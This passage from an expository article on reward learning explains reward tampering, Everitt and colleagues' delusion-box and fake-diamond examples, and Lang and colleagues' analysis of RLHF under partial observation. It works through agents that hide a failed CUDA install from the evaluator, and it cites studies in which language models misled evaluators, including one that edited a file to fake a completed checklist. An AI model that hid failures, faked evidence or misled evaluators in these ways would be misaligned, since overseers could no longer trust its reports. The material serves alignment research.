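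Rewards on instrumental states avoid this, because they depend only on observations that both models predict. But the designer still has to specify the reward for every instrumental state, including those the old model left out. Suppose the old model of the lamp contains only two states, "both buttons work" with a reward of 1 and "neither works" with a reward of 0. A new model adds "only the left button works". An affine reward that fits the old values has the form $\alpha x + (1-\alpha) y$, so the new state has a reward of $\alpha$, which the old model does not determine. Once the designer chooses $\alpha$, "only the right button works" must have a reward of $1-\alpha$.

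Kosoy suggests choosing the extension that varies least between states, or the one with the shortest description as a computer program. She points out that the first method usually leaves several candidates, and she doesn't know whether de Blanc's translation always produces an affine reward.

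## When the evaluator sees less than the agent

The evaluator, the person or program that assigns the reward, may see less than the agent does. If two events are equally probable given anything the evaluator could see, they are indistinguishable to it, and it can't reward one more than the other. But the agent may be able to tell them apart and bring about whichever is easier.

Suppose an agent can open the sealed box and turn over the two fair coins inside. The evaluator sees only the lamp, which lights up when the coins match. The evaluator wants both coins to show heads and values that outcome at 10. When the lamp is lit, it considers "both heads" and "both tails" equally likely, so it gives a reward of 5. When the lamp is dark, it gives no reward. The agent loses 2 when it turns a coin from tails to heads, and 1 when it turns one from heads to tails.

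| Coins at the start | What the agent does | Agent's reward after costs | True value after costs | Best possible true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | Nothing | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Both tails | Nothing | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| One of each | Turns the heads to tails | 4 | −1 | 8 |

The coins start different half the time, so the agent earns 4.5 on average. The lamp is always lit at the end, but three times out of four both coins show tails. The true value averages 2, though it could have averaged 8.

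The evaluator's estimate of 1/2 would be correct if the agent left the coins alone. Earlier, the policy cancelled out of the indicator because the agent acted only on the recorded history. Here the agent acts on the coins, which the evaluator never sees, so the meaning of a lit lamp depends on the agent's policy. The manager who whispered guests' ages to the wristband robot caused the same problem.

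### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent may also be able to change the evaluator's observations. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave an early example in 2011, the delusion box, which an agent builds around itself and its reward function. The box gives the agent complete control over the reward function's input. Tom Everitt and colleagues analyse this problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (revised 2021). In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving.

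In their model, neither the agent nor the reward function has access to the full state. For simplicity, they assume both receive the same observation, and they add a variable for how this observation relates to the facts that matter for the task. The agent tampers with the reward function's input if it pushes this relationship outside the range the designer intended. Taping a picture to a camera's lens does this, but turning the camera usually doesn't.

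In their example, an agent on a small grid has to push a diamond into a goal area. It sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a certain square to add a fake diamond to its view, and the fake diamond then stays in view wherever the agent goes. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

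Because the agent and the reward function share one view, an agent that covers it with stickers also blinds itself, so it has some reason to keep the view clear. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera without losing any information.

Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to remove the incentive to tamper. The first is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do. If some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, a reward function can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. On the grid, that policy is to go up one square, then right, then stop. But a designer who already knows the right policy could program it directly. A more useful reward function would determine from any history whether the task is complete, but such a function is hard to write when the agent can interfere with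 the evidence.

The second method, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, bases the reward on the agent's belief state, so a fake diamond earns nothing if the agent knows it is fake. The agent may later change the predictive model that produces its beliefs, which complicates this method. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would then reward the opposite behaviour under the second.

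An agent that anticipates this may try to stop anyone from improving its model. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest an agent that plans as if it will always use its current model, so that it has no reason either to protect the model or to change it. Their argument assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. For the reward to encourage the intended task, two more conditions must hold:

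- The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can look for beliefs that it misreads.
- Observations must sometimes reveal progress on the task. On the grid they do, because adding a fifth sticker clears the view again. An agent that learns to predict its future observations therefore has a reason to keep track of the real diamond.

A belief state contains no more information than the history, so any task that suits the second method also suits the first. But belief states are shorter and already contain what the agent uses to plan. With either method, the designer must still decide which outcomes to reward. Everitt and colleagues leave experimental tests to later work.

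### What human feedback teaches

Both methods give the reward function everything the agent has observed, or a summary of it. A human evaluator often can't take in that much. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models. In its simple form, people compare pairs of runs and say which they prefer, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent learns to maximise it. In one of the paper's examples, users rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it read.

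Let $\vec{s}$ be the sequence of states in a run, and let $G(\vec{s})$ be its true return, the sum of its rewards. The agent sees the states, but the evaluator sees only a sequence of observations, $\vec{o}$. From these, the evaluator forms a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$ about what happened and estimates the return:

$$\hat{G}(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s})$$

The belief can be any probability distribution, so the evaluator doesn't have to reason well. Given two runs, the evaluator prefers the first with probability

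$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\left(\hat{G}(\vec{o}) - \hat{G}(\vec{o}')\right)}}$$

This probability is 1/2 if the estimates are equal, and it gets closer to 1 the better the first run looks compared with the second. The number $\beta$ determines how consistently the evaluator picks the run that looks better. Real people choose less systematically than this, and Lang and colleagues expect that to cause problems at least as bad as those in their model.

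With enough comparisons, a program can recover the differences between the estimates by inverting this formula. But standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it mistakes the estimates for true returns. If each state always produces the same observation, it learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \hat{G}(O(\vec{s}))$$

up to a constant, where $O(\vec{s})$ is what the evaluator sees of the run. The agent then maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true average return, $J$.

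As in the previous section, replacing a hidden reward with its expected value is harmless if the expectation uses the agent's own correct probabilities. An evaluator's fixed belief can't match those probabilities under every policy, so using that belief to compute the expectation can change which policy is best.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can be wrong in two directions. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a run as $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and the underestimation error as $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. They write $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ for the averages under a policy, and compare the policy with a reference, usually the truly best one. They then define two kinds of failure:

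- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the reference. It looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ and a lower $J$. The evaluator underestimates it less, but the true return is worse.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. To show how giving information can be wasteful, the paper describes a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could summarise the past week in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. Spending the whole hour on the past week would inform the adviser better but leave no time for planning.

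Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that maximizes $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$.

The proof is short. For each run, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, so on average

$$\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$$

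The policy that RLHF selects has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy. Its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is therefore larger, and so is its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$, since the two differences are equal. The selected policy must then have a higher $\bar{E}^+$ or a lower $\bar{E}^-$, which are the two failures.

### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent first installs drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (a toolkit that needs those drivers) normally, or try to install it with a command that suppresses error messages.

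Installing only the drivers has a return of 1. If CUDA also installs successfully, the return is 11, and the log contains a success message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the CUDA installation fails visibly, the return is −4. If it fails and the agent hides the error, the return is $-4 - r$, where $r$ is how much the user minds the hiding, and the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

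Let $p_H$ be the evaluator's probability that such a silent log hides a failure. The evaluator estimates its return as

$$(1 - p_H) \times 1 + p_H(-4 - r) = 1 - p_H(5 + r)$$

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, $r = 1$ and $p_H = 1/2$. A silent log then looks like a return of −2:

| Policy after installing the drivers | True average return | Evaluator's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
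| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the last policy, although a normal installation is better. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. Suppressing errors pays because a failure with a silent log looks like −2, while a visible failure looks like −4. In general, hiding looks better than a normal installation when

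$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

When $r = 1$, the agent stops hiding errors only if the evaluator is more than 5/6 sure that silence means a hidden failure.

A more suspicious evaluator isn't always better. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. With $p_H = 0.9$, however, the evaluator estimates the return from stopping at −4.4. It correctly estimates the average return from a normal installation at −2.5, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it reduces the true return by 3.5.

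No value of $p_H$ makes the agent stop. If the evaluator trusts silence completely, stopping appears to be worth 1, but installing with errors suppressed appears to be worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, because a failed attempt looks the same as stopping and a successful one looks better. Lang and colleagues show that this holds whenever the probability of success is above 0 but below 1/3, the range in which stopping is actually best.

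In the second example, an agent installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation produces no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the user dislikes. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a success with a long log 4, and a visible failure −1. If the installation succeeds half the time, installing quietly is worth 2 on average and is the best policy. But if the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, it will give the agent an estimated 4.5 for installing nothing. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the agent produces the long log.

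The agent that installs nothing shows deceptive inflation, but it also meets the definition of overjustification, because the evaluator no longer underestimates it and its true return is lower than it could be. The agent has not justified anything, so the definition is broader than the story of the PhD student suggests.

In 2024, Lang and colleagues tested the predicted thresholds by training agents with a simulated evaluator, varying the evaluator's belief and the size of the penalty. The results for the CUDA example matched the theory exactly. In the NumPy example, the agent produced a long log in four cases where the theory predicted it would skip the installation. These tests of the mathematics used two tiny worlds and no human evaluators or language models.

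### An evaluator who knows the policy

The gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's policy and how the world works, and updates by Bayes' rule. The evaluator's estimate after each observation is then the true average return of all runs that produce that observation. Averaging these estimates over the observations gives the true average return of the policy.

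In the coin example, an evaluator who knows that the agent prefers to make tails also knows that a lit lamp means "both heads" only 1 time in 4. It therefore gives a reward of 2.5 instead of 5. The agent's costs average 0.5, so it nets 2, which is the true value. If the agent always makes both coins show heads, the evaluator gives a reward of 10 each time. After average costs of 2, the agent nets 8, so it now prefers the policy that the evaluator wants. The evaluator doesn't need the lamp for this, since it can calculate the average return from the policy alone.

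For this to work, the evaluator's belief has to change with every policy the agent considers. In the CUDA example, the correct $p_H$ is 0 for an agent that always stops after the drivers and 1 for one that always installs with errors suppressed. Neither value works if it stays fixed when the agent changes its policy. Lang and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the policy is known.

An evaluator also can't always solve the problem by choosing differently between the runs. Suppose an agent can leave a machine visibly broken, fake a repair or repair it properly. A fake repair always looks fine, while a proper one occasionally fails and leaves the machine looking broken. If the evaluator prefers machines that look fine, the agent should fake the repair, because that always works. If the evaluator prefers machines that look broken, the agent should leave the machine alone. No ranking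 of these two appearances makes a proper repair the agent's best choice. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

### What feedback can still reveal

Suppose now that the designer knows the evaluator's belief and corrects for it. The evaluator's choices reveal the estimates $\hat{G}$ up to a constant, and the designer has to work backwards from these to the true returns. Lang and colleagues write the belief as a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, with a row for each observation sequence and a column for each sequence of states. They prove that a return function $\tilde{G}$ fits the feedback exactly when

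$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The constant $c$ doesn't affect which policy is best. The set $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains every change to the returns that leaves the evaluator's estimates the same. The set $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains the return functions that come from adding up rewards for individual states. Their intersection is called the ambiguity.

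The ambiguity can be zero even if the evaluator is never certain what happened. Suppose the evaluator sees only whether a served guest looks like an adult or a minor, which is accurate 2/3 of the time, and that both ages are equally common. Let serving an adult be worth 2 and serving a minor −1. With a row for each look and a column for each age, the estimates are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

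Lang and colleagues use the same matrix in one of their examples. The matrix has an inverse, so a designer who learns that the estimates differ by 1 can calculate that the true returns differ by 3.

The ambiguity is not zero for the evaluator who sees only the lamp. In the next matrix, the rows stand for a lit and a dark lamp, and the columns for "both tails", "one of each" and "both heads":

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 & 1/2 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

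Returns of 10 for both tails and 0 for both heads would produce the same estimates, and so would returns of 100 and −90. The designer therefore can't tell from the feedback which outcome the evaluator wants. The same is true of any two events that the evaluator can't distinguish. A return function that adds 1 for the first event and subtracts 1 for the second has an estimate of 0 after every observation, so it belongs to $\ker \mathbf{B}$.

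Picking an arbitrary return function that fits the feedback can be worse than ignoring the problem. Standard RLHF values both heads and both tails at 5. A designer who happens to choose the returns of 100 and −90 gives the agent a strong reason to turn heads into tails.

The CUDA example has a similar ambiguity, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The feedback determines only the average of the two returns, weighted by the evaluator's belief. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally probable, returns of 1 for a normal success and 21 for one with errors suppressed fit the feedback as well as the true value of 11 for both.

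The NumPy example has no ambiguity about the returns, even though a silent log can mean either that the agent stopped or that it installed NumPy quietly. The reward for stopping also contributes to the returns of other runs, whose logs show clearly what happened. Those runs determine the return of the run in which the agent stops after Python, and the estimate for the silent log then determines the return of a quiet success.

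Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that knows the evaluator's belief. They set the penalties for hidden errors and for long logs to 1. Over ten training runs for each setting, each method always arrived at the same policy:

| Task and chance of success | What the evaluator believes about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF that knows the belief | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
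| CUDA, 50% | Hidden failure, 50% | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Install normally |
| CUDA, 10% | Hidden failure, 90% | Install normally | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 90% | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 10% | Install with a long log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Knowing the belief helped in three of the four cases. It didn't help in one of the two CUDA cases, where the feedback leaves the return ambiguous. The other CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and the paper attributes its good result to luck.

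The designer also has to know the belief accurately. If the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in $\mathbf{B}$ causes only a small error in the inferred returns, but what counts as small enough depends on the matrix. For guests whose looks are accurate 2/3 of the time, a designer who assumes 70% infers a difference of 2.5 between the returns instead of 3. If looks are accurate 51% of the time and the designer assumes 52%, the inferred difference is only 1.5.

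### Describing beliefs by features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that people form a probability for every possible sequence of states, and it would also be impractical for a designer to write all of these probabilities down.

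This example comes from an experiment that OpenAI described in 2017. Evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their praise taught the robot the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré also cite studies from 2024 in which language models misled evaluators. In one, a model changed a file so that a simulated evaluator would believe the model had completed a checklist. In another, people with limited time or expertise were misled by models into thinking the models' answers and programs were better than they were.

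If the designer knows that the evaluator thought the robot was holding the ball, the praise is still useful, because it shows that the evaluator values grasping. Lang and Forré give each run $\xi$ a list of true feature strengths, $\lambda(\xi)$, and each observation $o$ a list of the strengths that the evaluator believes in, $\epsilon(o)$. If $R$ gives the value of each feature, then the true return and the evaluator's estimate are

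$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle, \qquad \hat{G}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding up the results. The designer works out $R$ from the feedback, then applies $R$ to the true features.

Suppose there are two features, "the robot grasps the ball" and "the robot knocks something over". After watching one video, the evaluator believes the feature strengths are (1, 0) and gives a score of 5. After watching another, the evaluator believes they are (0, 1) and gives a score of −3. Grasping is therefore worth 5 and knocking something over is worth −3. If the hand in the first video was only in front of the ball and knocked nothing over, the true strengths are (0, 0). The designer should then give that run a return of 0, even though the evaluator gave it 5.

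A belief model is complete if the feedback determines the return of every run. Lang and Forré prove that a model is complete if the true feature list of every run is a linear combination of feature lists that the evaluator believes in after some observation. The two videos meet this condition because every pair is a linear combination of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The evaluator can be wrong about individual runs, as long as its beliefs are varied enough to meet the condition and the designer knows them.

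If the evaluator had seen only the first video, the value of knocking something over would be unknown, and so would the return of any run in which that happens. Prior knowledge can sometimes replace the missing feedback. For instance, if the designer knows that knocking something over is exactly as bad as grasping is good, the first score implies that knocking something over has a value of −5.

The designer also has to know the true features of each run, which may be as hard to determine as whether the run was good. For a mathematical proof, one feature might be "the proof is correct", which the evaluator may be unable to check. Lang and Forré point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" can represent any evaluator, but such a model is useless because we would need to know the return function to write the model down. Their approach helps only when the features and beliefs are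 easier to determine than the return function.

They therefore no longer require the designer to know the evaluator's exact features. A substitute model covers the true one if it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. If the substitute is also complete, the designer can use it to infer the returns. A substitute covers the true model if a linear translation turns the substitute's features into the evaluator's in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs about each observation.

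Lang and Forré suggest building such a substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model. They draw on work with sparse autoencoders, which use linear maps to turn a language model's internal representations into features that people can interpret. Their paper is theoretical, and they call the proposal preliminary. To test it, researchers would have to check whether the model's features include the ones evaluators care about, and whether the model represents what evaluators wrongly believe as well as what actually happened.
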